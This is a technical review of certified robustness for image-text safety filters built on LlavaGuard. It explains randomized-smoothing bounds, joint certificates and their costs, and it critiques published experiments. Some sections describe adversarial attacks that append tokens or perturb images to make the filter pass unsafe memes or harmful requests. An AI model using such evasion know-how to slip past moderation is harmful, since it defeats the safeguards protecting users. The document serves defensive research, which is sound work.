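For a picture with Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio of a noisy copy (attacked probability divided by clean probability) depends on how far the copy lies from the clean picture in the direction of the attack. If that distance is s and the attack has l2 size r, the ratio is

exp( (r·s − r²/2) / σ² )

With r = σ = 1, a copy at s = 0 has a ratio of 0.61, and a copy at s = 2 has a ratio of 4.48. The ratio can take any positive value, and the chance that a copy has any particular value is zero. So there is always a cut-off with exactly the required share of copies below it.

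Text behaves differently. Suppose the text is a single token, a, and the noise changes it to b in a quarter of the copies. If the attacker replaces a with b, the noise changes b back to a in a quarter of the copies.

| Token in the noisy copy | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

Only two ratios are possible, one for each token, so all copies with the same token tie. Suppose also that the base model answers "unsafe" on 99% of clean copies. The worst model answers "unsafe" on the copies with the lowest ratios, but no cut-off gives exactly 99%, because including only the copies with token a gives 75% and including all copies gives 100%.

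*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) solved this by letting the worst model take a fraction of the last group. Here it takes all of a and 0.24 of b's 0.25. Its vote share under attack is 0.25 + 0.24 × 3 = 0.97, so the text attack alone can lower the vote share by at most two percentage points.

### The bound as a knapsack problem

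Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe this calculation as a fractional knapsack problem. Each possible noisy text z is an item. Its weight is its clean probability and its value is its attacked probability. The task is to pack a total weight of exactly p_A with the smallest possible value, and it is permissible to cut an item and pack only part of it:

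minimise Σ h(z) · p(z | attacked text), subject to Σ h(z) · p(z | clean text) = p_A

Here h(z), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of item z that goes into the bag. The best strategy is to pack items in order of increasing ratio. For example, leaving out 0.01 of a to make room for all of b would raise the model's share under attack from 0.97 to 0.74/3 + 0.75 = 0.997, making the model less vulnerable. Any other exchange of low-ratio copies for high-ratio ones also raises the total.

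The same rule covers Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues apply the rule to images and recover Cohen and colleagues' formula, where the flat boundary appears as the set of copies below a cut-off.

Cutting an item may look unrealistic, since a model that sees only the token b either answers "unsafe" or doesn't. If the token were the model's only input, a clean share of at least 0.99 would force it to answer "unsafe" on both tokens, and the attack would have no effect. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter 0–1 version of the problem, in which items can't be cut, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, and they used the fractional version in all their experiments.

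With a noisy picture as a second input, the fraction becomes realistic, because a model can answer "unsafe" on 96% of the copies with b and "safe" on the 4% whose pictures have some unusual pattern of noise. So for a jointly smoothed model, 0.97 is the true worst case even if the attacker doesn't change the picture.

### Why the worst case depends on both ratios together

The defender adds noise to the image and text independently, so the likelihood ratio of a noisy image-text pair is the product of the image's ratio and the text's ratio. The worst-case model ranks noisy pairs by this product.

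Suppose the attacker also shifts the picture by r = 1, with σ = 1. The worst model with a clean share of 0.99 answers "unsafe" on every copy where the product of the token's ratio and the picture's ratio is at most about 10.5. If the token is a, with a ratio of 1/3, the picture's ratio can be as high as 31.5, so s can be as high as 3.95. If the token is b, these limits drop to 3.5 and 1.75.

The model thus applies a stricter cut-off to the picture when the text already looks like an attack. Delattre and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that, in general, no pair of separate thresholds for the text ratio and the picture ratio can reproduce this rule. In the example, a text threshold that admits only token a limits the clean share to 0.75, which is too low. A text threshold that admits both tokens leaves a single picture cut-off, s = 2.33, for both. The model with that cut-off keeps a share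 of 0.908 under attack, but the true worst model keeps only 0.830, so a defender who considered only separate thresholds would overstate the guaranteed robustness.

Delattre and colleagues illustrate the proposition with two tokens whose ratios are 1 and a much larger number M. These ratios can't occur together, because likelihood ratios must average to 1 over the clean copies. The proposition is still correct, as the ratios of 1/3 and 3 show.

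### The joint bound

Theorem 4.2 in the paper turns the ranking into a formula. Write γ(z) for the text ratio of noisy text z, and t for the threshold on the product. The share of clean copies at or below the threshold is

F(t) = Σ p(z | clean text) · Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ(z)) )

The sum runs over all possible noisy texts. For each one, the Φ term is the share of noisy pictures that the worst model accepts alongside that text. The defender finds the threshold t* at which F(t*) = p_A. The vote share under attack is then at least

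V = Σ p(z | attacked text) · Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t* − ln γ(z)) − r/σ )

The extra −r/σ appears because the attack moves the noisy pictures towards the region that the worst model classifies as "safe". The pieces in the example are as follows.

| Token | Pictures accepted, clean | Pictures accepted, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| a | 99.996% | 99.8% |
| b | 96.0% | 77.4% |

Weighting the middle column by 0.75 and 0.25 gives the clean share of 0.99. Weighting the last column by 0.25 and 0.75 gives V = 0.830.

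For any given token, the pictures whose product equals t exactly form a flat sheet, and Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing on it. Ties therefore don't matter, and F rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so exactly one threshold fits. For text alone, F rises in steps. In the example, it jumps from 0 to 0.75 at t = 1/3 and from 0.75 to 1 at t = 3, so it never equals 0.99.

The two inputs can be combined without a smooth F, although Delattre and colleagues present it as the key. A smooth F makes the calculation convenient, since a defender can find t* by trial and error. But ties do not reduce robustness, because Lee and colleagues' fraction handles them exactly. Bojchevski and colleagues had already multiplied ratios in this way for the edges and words of a graph, where both kinds of noise produce ties. Ties also return whenever the attacker leaves the picture alone, because every picture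 then has a ratio of 1, however much noise the defender adds.

Both single-input bounds are special cases of the theorem. If the text stays the same, then every γ(z) is 1, the sums disappear, and V becomes Cohen and colleagues' Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which is 0.908 here. If the change to the picture shrinks to zero, the worst model accepts all pictures with a and 96% of those with b, and V approaches the knapsack bound of 0.97. The Gaussian noise then provides the fraction that the knapsack solution needed.

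Delattre and colleagues also prove that V never rises as r grows, so the defender only has to check the largest allowed change to the picture. The ratios average to 1 over the clean copies for any size of attack, but a larger change spreads them further apart, which makes more low-ratio copies available to the worst model.

### Adding and chaining the separate bounds

In the example, the text attack alone lowers the vote by at most 0.02 and the picture attack alone by at most 0.082. A defender might subtract both losses from 0.99 and claim a guaranteed vote of 0.888. The next table compares this method with the joint bound and chaining. The last column gives the largest change to the picture at which each method still guarantees a majority for "unsafe" when the attacker also replaces the token.

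| Method | Promised share at r = 1 | Largest r with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the losses (invalid) | 0.888 | 2.28 |
| Joint bound | 0.830 | 2.07 |
| Chaining, text first | 0.811 | 1.88 |
| Chaining, picture first | 0.723 | 1.36 |

Adding the separate certificates fails because the amount an attack can lower the vote share depends on the share it starts from. The picture attack can lower a share of 0.99 by at most 0.082. Once the text attack has lowered the share to 0.97, the same change to the picture can lower it by up to another 0.159.

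Adding the losses from separate certificates can give an invalid result even when both inputs are of the same type. Take two Gaussian inputs with p_A = 0.99 and a change of one σ to each. Subtracting both losses from p_A gives 0.825, which is invalid because it exceeds the joint bound of 0.819. With changes of half a σ, the same method gives 0.942, which is valid because it is below the joint bound of 0.947. A defender has to compute the joint bound to know whether the result is valid, which makes adding the losses unnecessary.

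Chaining avoids the problem because its second step starts from the result of the first, here a share of 0.97 after the text attack. The true share may be higher, but Chen and colleagues prove that a higher starting share never reduces the final bound, so the bound still holds.

The result depends on the order, as it does with the edges and words of a graph. Starting with the picture lowers the share to 0.908, and from there each further loss on the text falls on copies with a ratio of 3. The defender can compute the result for both orders and use the higher one.

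All this requires a single smoothed model with noise in both inputs. The defender can't chain a certificate from a model with noise only in the image with one from a model with noise only in the text. When the text changes, nothing limits how far the image-noise model's vote share may fall, so the image certificate has no valid vote share to start from.

Separate certified budgets for the picture and the text don't cover an attack on both either. In the example, the picture has a budget of 2.33 if the text is unchanged, and replacing the token is harmless if the picture is unchanged. An attacker who replaces the token and changes the picture by 2.2 stays within both budgets, but the worst model's share drops to 0.45 and the answer changes.

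In the slides for their paper, Delattre and colleagues conclude that multimodal robustness "cannot be obtained by independently certifying image and text". This is right for two separately smoothed models and for two budgets quoted together, but too broad for a jointly smoothed model, where the two single-input formulas can be combined into a joint certificate. Applied in the better order, they give a bound only two percentage points below the exact one in the example. The drop from 0.908 to 0.830 occurs because the attacker can also change the text, and no method can avoid it without more information about the base model.

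### A larger vocabulary makes text harder to certify

Real texts have many tokens, and each could become any of thousands of others. The most direct extension of the example is uniform replacement, where each token stays the same with probability 1 − β and becomes each of the other V_0 − 1 tokens in the vocabulary with probability α = β/(V_0 − 1).

If the attacker changes d tokens, the ratio of a noisy text depends on only two counts. Among the d changed positions, let i be the number where the noisy text differs from the clean text, and j the number where it differs from the attacked text. The ratio is (α/(1 − β))^(j − i), and the clean probability of all texts with the same i and j is

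C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (V_0 − 2)^(i + j − d) · α^i · (1 − β)^(d − i)

For d = 8, this reduces more than 10³⁷ possible token sequences to 45 groups.

Chen and colleagues prove that, at a fixed vote share and moderate noise, a larger vocabulary can only weaken the certificate. The figures below show the size of this effect when the attacker replaces one token, using the formulas above with p_A = 0.99 and β = 0.25. The first row is the worked example.

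| Possible tokens | Bound, picture unchanged | Bound, picture shifted by σ | Largest picture change with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.07σ |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.77σ |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.40σ |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.18σ |
| 50,257 | 0.24 | 0.19 | none |

The noise often turns the attacked token back into the original when there are only two possible tokens, but almost never when there are 50,257. The original token then appears in 75% of the clean copies but in only about one in 200,000 of the attacked ones, so for the worst model, 75 percentage points of the "unsafe" vote can come from copies that almost never occur after the attack.

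### Random words or blanks

The defender can also hide tokens behind a blank marker instead of replacing them. Chen and colleagues call this the absorbing kernel, where a kernel is a rule for adding noise. If each token becomes blank with probability β, a noisy copy looks the same before and after the attack only when all d changed tokens are blank. This has probability β^d, and the bound is

p_A − (1 − β^d)

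This bound has the same form as the one for randomized ablation, with β^d as the overlap after d changes. For β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the bound is 0.24 after one change, 0.05 after two, 0.006 after three and zero after four.

Delattre and colleagues chose random replacement for attacks that append tokens because the bound for blanks shrinks exponentially with d. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is a weak reason. They prove that random replacement does at least as well as blanks at the same vote share and moderate noise, but that the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. They compared how many tokens each method certified for a vocabulary of 50,257 at two noise levels and six vote shares. The methods tied in eleven of the twelve cases, and random replacement certified one more token in the other.

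The vote shares can differ because a blank marker shows which words are missing, whereas with random replacement the model must infer which words are wrong. Chen and colleagues tested detectors of harmful requests, using a separate model to repair each noisy text first. When changes were allowed anywhere in the text, blanks certified an average of 1.82 changed tokens with Llama 3 as the detector, compared with 1.54 for random replacement. With GPT-4o, the averages were 2.00 for blanks and 2.02 for random replacement.

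Blanks also give the joint theorem a particularly simple form. As long as p_A is above 1 − β^d, the bound is

V = β^d · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p_A − 1 + β^d) / β^d ) − r/σ )

The formal version of the theorem excludes this case because it assumes the attack creates no noisy texts that were impossible before. The formula still holds, because the worst-case model outputs "safe" on any such text.

With one changed token, β = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and r = σ, V is 0.193. Chaining works better with the picture first (0.158) than with the text first (0.044), the opposite of the earlier example. Adding the losses also gives 0.158 and is valid here, because an attack on text with blanks lowers the share by the same 0.75 whatever its starting value. The rule against adding therefore has exceptions, but they depend on the noise.

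### Why text certificates use a very low threshold

A bound of 0.24 is too low to certify a majority vote. Under blanks with β = 0.25, even a model that flagged every clean copy could not keep a majority after one token changed. Chen and colleagues therefore certify a detector that raises the alarm at a much lower vote share, 0.000046. To set this threshold, they drew 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a benign set. When the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the true false-alarm rate for that prompt is below 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) = 0.000046 with 99% confidence.

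At this threshold, a clean share of 0.99 with β = 0.25 certifies three changed tokens. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In a separate test on six combinations of detector and noise, with β = 0.1, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certificate from about 1.6 tokens to zero. Delattre and colleagues use the same threshold for their image-text filter.

Text certificates are weak partly because changing words can change what a text means. Suppose a request is harmful only because of K particular words, so an attacker who changes all of them makes it harmless. A correct detector should then stop flagging it, so no certificate for that detector should cover K changes. The noise hides all K words with probability β^K, so if the detector relies on those words, the clean share cannot exceed 1 − β^K. With blanks, the bound for K changes is then zero, so the certificate does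 not cover them.

For longer texts, the noise is the tighter limit. Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful request five times and estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker would have to change to remove the harmful meaning. By this estimate, an ideal detector could tolerate an average of 14.60 changes. Random replacement with β = 0.25 could certify at most 7.96, even with the best vote share the noise allowed, and the measured average for Llama 3 was 6.62. Most of the gap between 14.60 and 6.62 therefore came from the noise, which replaces important and unimportant words equally often, and a better proof based on the same vote share could not have closed it.

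The hand estimate assumes that a detector stops flagging a request once the harmful words are gone. When GPT-4o filled in the blanks before detection, the average certificate on the original requests rose to 2.76 tokens, above the maximum of 2.12 from the hand estimate. GPT-4o could guess a harmful request from the remaining words, so the detector kept flagging texts after the harmful words were gone. A larger certificate is not an improvement in such cases, because those texts may no longer have been harmful.

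### Attacks that change the length of the text

The theorem compares texts position by position, so all texts must have the same length. Delattre and colleagues fill up short texts with padding tokens. Appending three tokens then counts as replacing three padding tokens, regardless of the original message's length.

They state that the framework also handles tokens inserted elsewhere, but one insertion can count as many changes. A word inserted at the start of a ten-word message moves every later word by one position, so the attack counts as eleven changes unless some neighbouring words are the same. That is far more than these certificates cover. Chen and colleagues list insertions and deletions among the attacks that their certificates do not handle.

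### Computing the joint certificate

For a given text budget d and image budget ε, Delattre and colleagues' procedure has five steps.

1. Draw noisy copies of the picture and text together, run the base model on each, and use the Clopper–Pearson method to find a lower bound on the clean vote share.
2. List the possible text ratios for attacks within the budget, with their clean and attacked probabilities.
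3. Set r = ε and search for the threshold t* at which F equals the lower bound from step 1.
4. Insert t* into V to get the lowest possible vote share for that text attack.
5. Take the smallest V over all allowed text attacks, and issue the certificate if it is above the detector's threshold.

With random replacement, any two attacks that change d tokens produce the same groups. Chen and colleagues prove this by reordering the positions and relabelling the tokens, which turns one attack into the other without changing any probability. Step 2 therefore needs only one calculation for each number of changed tokens, instead of one for every possible text, which would be infeasible. Noise that favours synonyms would break this symmetry, because some words have more synonyms than others.

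The search in step 3 repeatedly halves an interval that contains ln t*. An interval of width 10 shrinks below 0.001 after 14 halvings. The defender then uses the lower end, because a threshold slightly too low makes V slightly too low, which is safe. To find the largest certified ε, the defender runs a second halving search over ε, repeating the first search for each ε tried, and again keeps the lower end.

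Implementations should follow the theorem, because the paper's later appendix on text noise reverses the final test. The appendix accepts a radius when V is at most the threshold, but V must stay above it.

### A first check on census data

Delattre and colleagues tried the method on Adult, a census dataset that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It combines numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. The model was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker could shift the numerical features by up to ε in the l2 norm and change up to d categories.

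With the categories fixed (d = 0), the certificates reached ε = 1.9, where certified accuracy was still above 30%. With two changed categories, no certificate went beyond ε = 0.75. The numerical features are measured in standard deviations, so ε = 1.9 allows a shift of 1.9 standard deviations in one feature, or 0.95 in each of four.

The noise alone could plausibly cause a fall of this size. Under the paper's default noise of β = 0.25, a category with two values behaves exactly like the tokens a and b, and protecting it reduces the numerical budget only slightly. By the earlier calculation, protecting a field with 16 values, such as education, reduces the budget from 2.33σ to 0.18σ at a vote share of 0.99. Part of the loss on Adult may therefore come from replacing categories at the same rate however many values they have. The defender could choose a different β for each field, as Bojchevski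 and colleagues did for edges and words.

A linear model also allows a sharper test, which Delattre and colleagues do not report. Its score can change by at most ε times the l2 norm of the numerical weights, plus the largest changes that switching d categories can cause. This gives the exact joint budget of the original model without smoothing. Comparing that budget with the certificates would show how much of the fall from 1.9 to 0.75 reflects a real weakness in the model and how much comes from the noise and the worst-case bound.

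## An image-text safety filter: what a joint certificate costs

Delattre and colleagues applied their joint bound to a filter that labels image-text pairs as safe or unsafe. In their main test, protecting both inputs instead of one lowered each input's average certified budget by only about 6%.

This result depends on an unusual decision rule. The filter flags a pair if the base model classifies more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, as unsafe. Under a majority vote, the same noise would have given no joint certificates. Delattre and colleagues do not report how often such a sensitive filter flags harmless pairs.

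### Pairs that are harmful only in combination

The phrase "love the way you smell today" is harmless, and so is a picture of a skunk, but together they form an insult. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) uses this example to explain why moderation has to consider both inputs. Many memes in the dataset from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) are hateful only when the text and image are combined.

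Delattre and colleagues selected 400 such pairs from this dataset. They removed texts that the filter flagged on their own, erased the writing from the remaining images with an image-editing model, and removed images that the filter flagged on their own. They then kept the pairs that the filter flagged when given both parts. Because they used the filter's own output to label pairs as unsafe, the test cannot measure how many hateful memes the filter misses.

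The base model comes from *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), which trained vision-language models to judge images against a written safety policy. LlavaGuard normally returns a rating, a category and a reason. Delattre and colleagues gave it a meme's image and text and asked for one word, "Safe" or "Unsafe". Their policy covers the text, the image and the combination of the two, and they assume that the attacker cannot change the policy.

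### The certified budgets

The attacker wants the filter to pass an unsafe pair. In the main test, the attacker can add up to d tokens to the end of the text and change the image by up to ε in the l2 norm. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image and cleans it with a denoiser. The defender also replaces each token in the appended part with probability β = 0.25, choosing the new token at random. Each certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.01.

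Delattre and colleagues report averages for about 100 pairs.

| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The averages cover only pairs for which the text-only or joint method certified something, so they are higher than they would be for a random sample of the 400. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 3.76 lets every colour value change by about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps.

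The two figures in the last row do not form a single guarantee, because the image radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker appends one token. In a related test, the average image radius at each pair's largest text budget was 3.21.

Certified accuracy covers both changes at once. For three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, it was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. With five or more tokens, almost no pairs had a certificate, partly because the number of copies limits how many tokens can be certified. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, 10,000 unanimous votes can certify at most five appended tokens at β = 0.25, and a pair with more than two dissenting votes cannot be certified for five.

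Joint protection weakens the text guarantee much more when the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the text. The average text budget then falls from 1.02 tokens with text noise only to 0.33 with the joint method. Delattre and colleagues attribute the low figures to the examples. In one meme, which reads "Look how many people love you", replacing "love" with "hate" can change the filter's answer.

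This explains why both budgets are small, but not why the joint one is only a third as large, since the same kind of edit applies to both methods. Image noise is the more likely cause. Certifying a single replaced token at β = 0.25 requires a vote share above 0.75, and noise in the image can lower the share below that for a pair that would otherwise barely qualify.

### Where the original message ends

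Delattre and colleagues report that, at σ = 1, more text noise raises the certified number of appended tokens but leaves fewer image-text pairs with any certificate.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a certificate | 82.35% | 70.59% | 58.82% | 41.18% |
| Average appended tokens | 2.29 | 3.07 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Average image radius at that text budget | 4.99 | 3.21 | 3.24 | 4.57 |

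(The percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so this test cannot have used exactly 100 pairs.)

At β = 1, the defender replaces every appended token, so the base model never receives the attacker's text. The average of eight tokens is just the largest budget tested. A filter that deleted the appended tokens would be equally robust to them.

The main test adds noise only to the tokens an attacker has appended. This is possible in an experiment, where the original message is available, but a deployed filter receives the message and the appended tokens as one continuous text. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender does not know where the original ends. They keep the first ten tokens of a prompt and add noise to everything after them. If the defender did know the boundary, the filter could delete the appended tokens and would not need a text certificate.

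Ignoring the end of a message can also be a mistake. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions that ends with "Do not answer this", which a reader may reasonably consider harmless. They conclude that budgets for appended text should not be too large.

### A second dataset

*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) pairs harmful questions with related images to test whether chat models will answer them. According to *SGM* (2025), it contains 1,680 questions in 13 categories, each with three types of image. Delattre and colleagues ran their method on 1,680 samples without retuning it. Only 126 samples (7.5%) were unsafe in combination but safe separately.

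On this subset, the average budgets were 3.62 tokens for the text and 3.37 for the image, compared with 3.07 and 3.76 on the memes. The method therefore works on more than one dataset, but the kind of pair it targets is rare in a general safety benchmark. Many of the other samples are unsafe because of one input alone. A good filter would flag them whatever the other input contained, so an attacker gains less from changing both.

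### How much the threshold contributes

When only the image changes, the certified radius for a decision threshold τ is

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

For a majority vote, τ is one half and the second term is zero. For τ = 0.000046, the second term is −3.91, so the low threshold adds 3.91σ to the radius of every pair that already had one.

The slides for the paper give the majority-vote formula, but the reported average radius of 3.99 must come from the low threshold. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.31σ under majority voting, which is at most 3.31 because the paper's image experiments use σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. With the low threshold, the largest possible radius is 3.61 for σ = 0.5 and 7.22 for σ = 1, so the average of 3.99 requires σ = 1.

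Subtracting 3.91 from 3.99 leaves 0.08, the lowest average that a majority vote could give, because pairs with less than half of the vote would fall to zero and not below it. Depending on how vote shares vary between pairs, the majority-vote average could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.83. The text budgets suggest a value towards the upper end, since certifying three appended tokens requires a vote share above 0.98. Even at 1.83, the threshold accounts for more than half of the average image radius.

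The joint certificate depends on it completely. The next table gives the calculated budgets for a pair with a vote share of 0.99, σ = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Threshold | Image radius, text unchanged | Image radius, one token appended | Most appended tokens, image unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.33 | none | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.61 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.65 | 3.50 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 5.42 | 4.40 | 3 |
| 0.000046 | 6.24 | 5.31 | 3 |

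A threshold of 0.001 would therefore keep most of the joint budget for such a pair while allowing about 20 times as many "unsafe" votes on harmless pairs. Pairs with other vote shares can lose more of their budget. In Chen and colleagues' text-only test with random replacement, the average budget fell from 1.63 tokens to 1.37 at a threshold of 0.0001, 1.11 at 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.01.

Delattre and colleagues call the low threshold conservative because an attack succeeds only if it removes almost every "unsafe" vote. This reasoning applies to unsafe pairs, for which a lower threshold makes the filter harder to evade and a certificate easier to obtain. They also expect similar results at other thresholds because the certified budgets change steadily in one direction. But a steady change doesn't ensure similar results, since the budgets can fall to zero, as they do in the table.

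### False alarms on safe pairs

A filter that flagged everything would be certified on every unsafe pair, so the budgets mean little without a false-alarm rate. The 400 pairs in the main test and the pairs used for the accuracy figures are all unsafe. Delattre and colleagues checked that Gaussian noise alone does not lead to "unsafe" answers, but they don't report how often the filter flags safe pairs at their threshold.

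The threshold comes from Chen and colleagues, who set it using harmless text prompts and different detectors. They instructed each detector to label unclear requests as safe. They note that they chose the threshold on the same prompts that showed no false alarms, so the zero false-alarm rate is not an independent estimate. It is even weaker evidence about a different model that receives noisy images.

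Suppose the phrase about smelling nice appears with a picture of a rose. If the noise makes the rose look like a skunk in one copy out of 20,000, the unsafe share is 0.005% and the filter should flag the pair. An attacker could exploit this to get harmless posts blocked. In the worst case, an image change of 0.35σ could push a safe pair with an unsafe share of 0.001% over the threshold.

The 10,000 copies in the experiments are also too few to certify a safe pair as safe. Even if none receives an "unsafe" vote, the upper bound on the unsafe share is 0.046%, ten times the threshold. Bringing the bound below the threshold takes about 100,000 copies with no "unsafe" votes.

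Running the smoothed filter on either of two existing datasets would show how many harmless pairs it blocks. The Hateful Memes dataset includes benign confounders, which are copies of hateful memes with the image or text replaced to make them harmless. These confounders make up 40% of the memes in the parts of the dataset that *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes. The benchmark in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) has one set of pairs that are unsafe only in combination and another set for detecting oversensitive models.

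### Computing time

Almost all the computing time goes into running LlavaGuard on the noisy copies, and the joint calculation adds less than a second per pair. With 10,000 copies on an H100 graphics card, an image certificate takes about 156 seconds and a joint one about 500 seconds, because the defender repeats the process for several text budgets. At that rate, one card could jointly certify about 170 pairs a day. At the image-only speed, the 100,000 copies needed to clear a safe pair would take about 26 minutes.

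More efficient processing cuts the 500 seconds by about 30% without changing the certificate. A faster version, which handles up to eight appended tokens in one pass, takes 44 seconds but lowers the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens. The 2.07 and 1.48 are well below the main results, so this test probably used different pairs or settings.

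### An attack on the smoothed filter

Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter directly on 20 pairs. They alternated between changing the appended tokens and changing the image, aiming to raise the share of noisy copies that the base model labels "safe".

They define the resulting figure in two incompatible ways. In their discussion, they treat it as the average share of "safe" answers, which is consistent with the proof and is almost certainly what they meant. They also define it as the share of trials in which the attack crosses the decision threshold. The figure was 74.3% for attacks within the certified budgets, so under that definition the certificates would have failed most of the time.

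On that reading, attacked pairs still got "unsafe" answers on about 26% of copies, thousands of times the threshold. Tripling the image budget raised the "safe" share only to 76.6%, and allowing four extra tokens raised it to 90.2%. None of these attacks came close to evading the filter, but a majority vote would typically have passed the attacked pairs as safe, so the low threshold also stops the attack in practice.

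The attack was fairly weak, with only 20 steps. Chen and colleagues used up to 500 steps against a filter without random noise, and their success rate rose from 88.0% after 100 steps to 99.3% after 500. They also found that random noise makes it hard for such attacks to find changes that work, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no better one exists.

### Why keeping half of each input certified nothing

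Delattre and colleagues also tried to certify about 100 of the memes using sampled copies, as Wang and colleagues' MMCert does. Each copy kept a random share of the text tokens and of the image patches (small blocks of the image). They report that no pair passed the threshold once any of the input was missing. The last column below shows the calculated vote share that a pair needs for a certificate against one changed element, even if the threshold is close to zero.

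| Share of each input kept | Pairs above the threshold | Average vote share | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | – |
| 50% | 0 of 100 | 0.120 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0 of 100 | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0 of 100 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0 of 100 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

The zeros are possible with a threshold of one half, but not with 0.000046. No vote share can exceed 1, so if the average over 100 pairs is 0.12, at least 12 pairs must be above 0.000046. A threshold of one half also matches the rule in Wang and colleagues' proof that the winning label must keep more votes than the runner-up. The comparison therefore seems to use a majority vote for MMCert and a threshold about 11,000 times lower for the joint method.

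Using the low threshold for both would help MMCert, but probably not much. Changing one element affects every copy that contains it, so a pair needs a vote share above 0.50 when half of each input is kept. The average pair falls well below the required share at every setting. Some individual pairs may reach it, but the published averages cannot show how many.

Delattre and colleagues attribute the failure to the task, because the label often depends on a few specific words and image details together, and random sampling is likely to remove at least one of them. If the filter needs one particular word and one particular patch, and each copy keeps half of each input, only a quarter of the copies contain both. No keep fraction solves this, because the certificate requires a vote share above the chance of keeping one clue, and the chance of keeping both is always lower. No method should certify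 such an image-text pair against arbitrary replacements, because replacing the crucial word may make the meme harmless.

By contrast, a few random frames are often enough for emotion recognition, because a face shows much the same emotion from one frame to the next.

But missing clues do not explain all the figures. If every "unsafe" answer required particular clues to survive, keeping a tenth as much of the input would cut the average vote share to a tenth or less. Keeping 5% instead of 50% cut it only to about a seventh, from 0.120 to 0.018. Some pairs may contain several clues that can replace each other, or the filter may sometimes flag meaningless fragments. The second possibility would be a problem for the joint method too, because 0.018 is nearly 400 times its threshold.

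The comparison also favours the joint method because its images pass through a denoiser, while Delattre and colleagues don't describe repairing the sampled inputs or retraining on them. Wang and colleagues did retrain their models on partial inputs.

Moreover, sampling removes words from the whole text, while the joint method, in its main results, leaves the original message intact. The joint method also performs poorly when it adds noise to the whole text. With σ = 1 and β = 0.25, the filter's accuracy on unsafe pairs was 91% with noise only in the appended part and 33% with noise throughout. At β = 0.5, the figures were 85% and 2%.

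A fairer comparison would restrict both methods to appended text and use the same threshold. MMCert could then keep the whole original message and sample only from the appended tokens and the image. But Delattre and colleagues tried keeping all of the text with 20% of the image and certified nothing, so the image would probably still prevent certification. Gaussian noise has an advantage on images because it blurs every part of the picture a little and leaves the important details in place.
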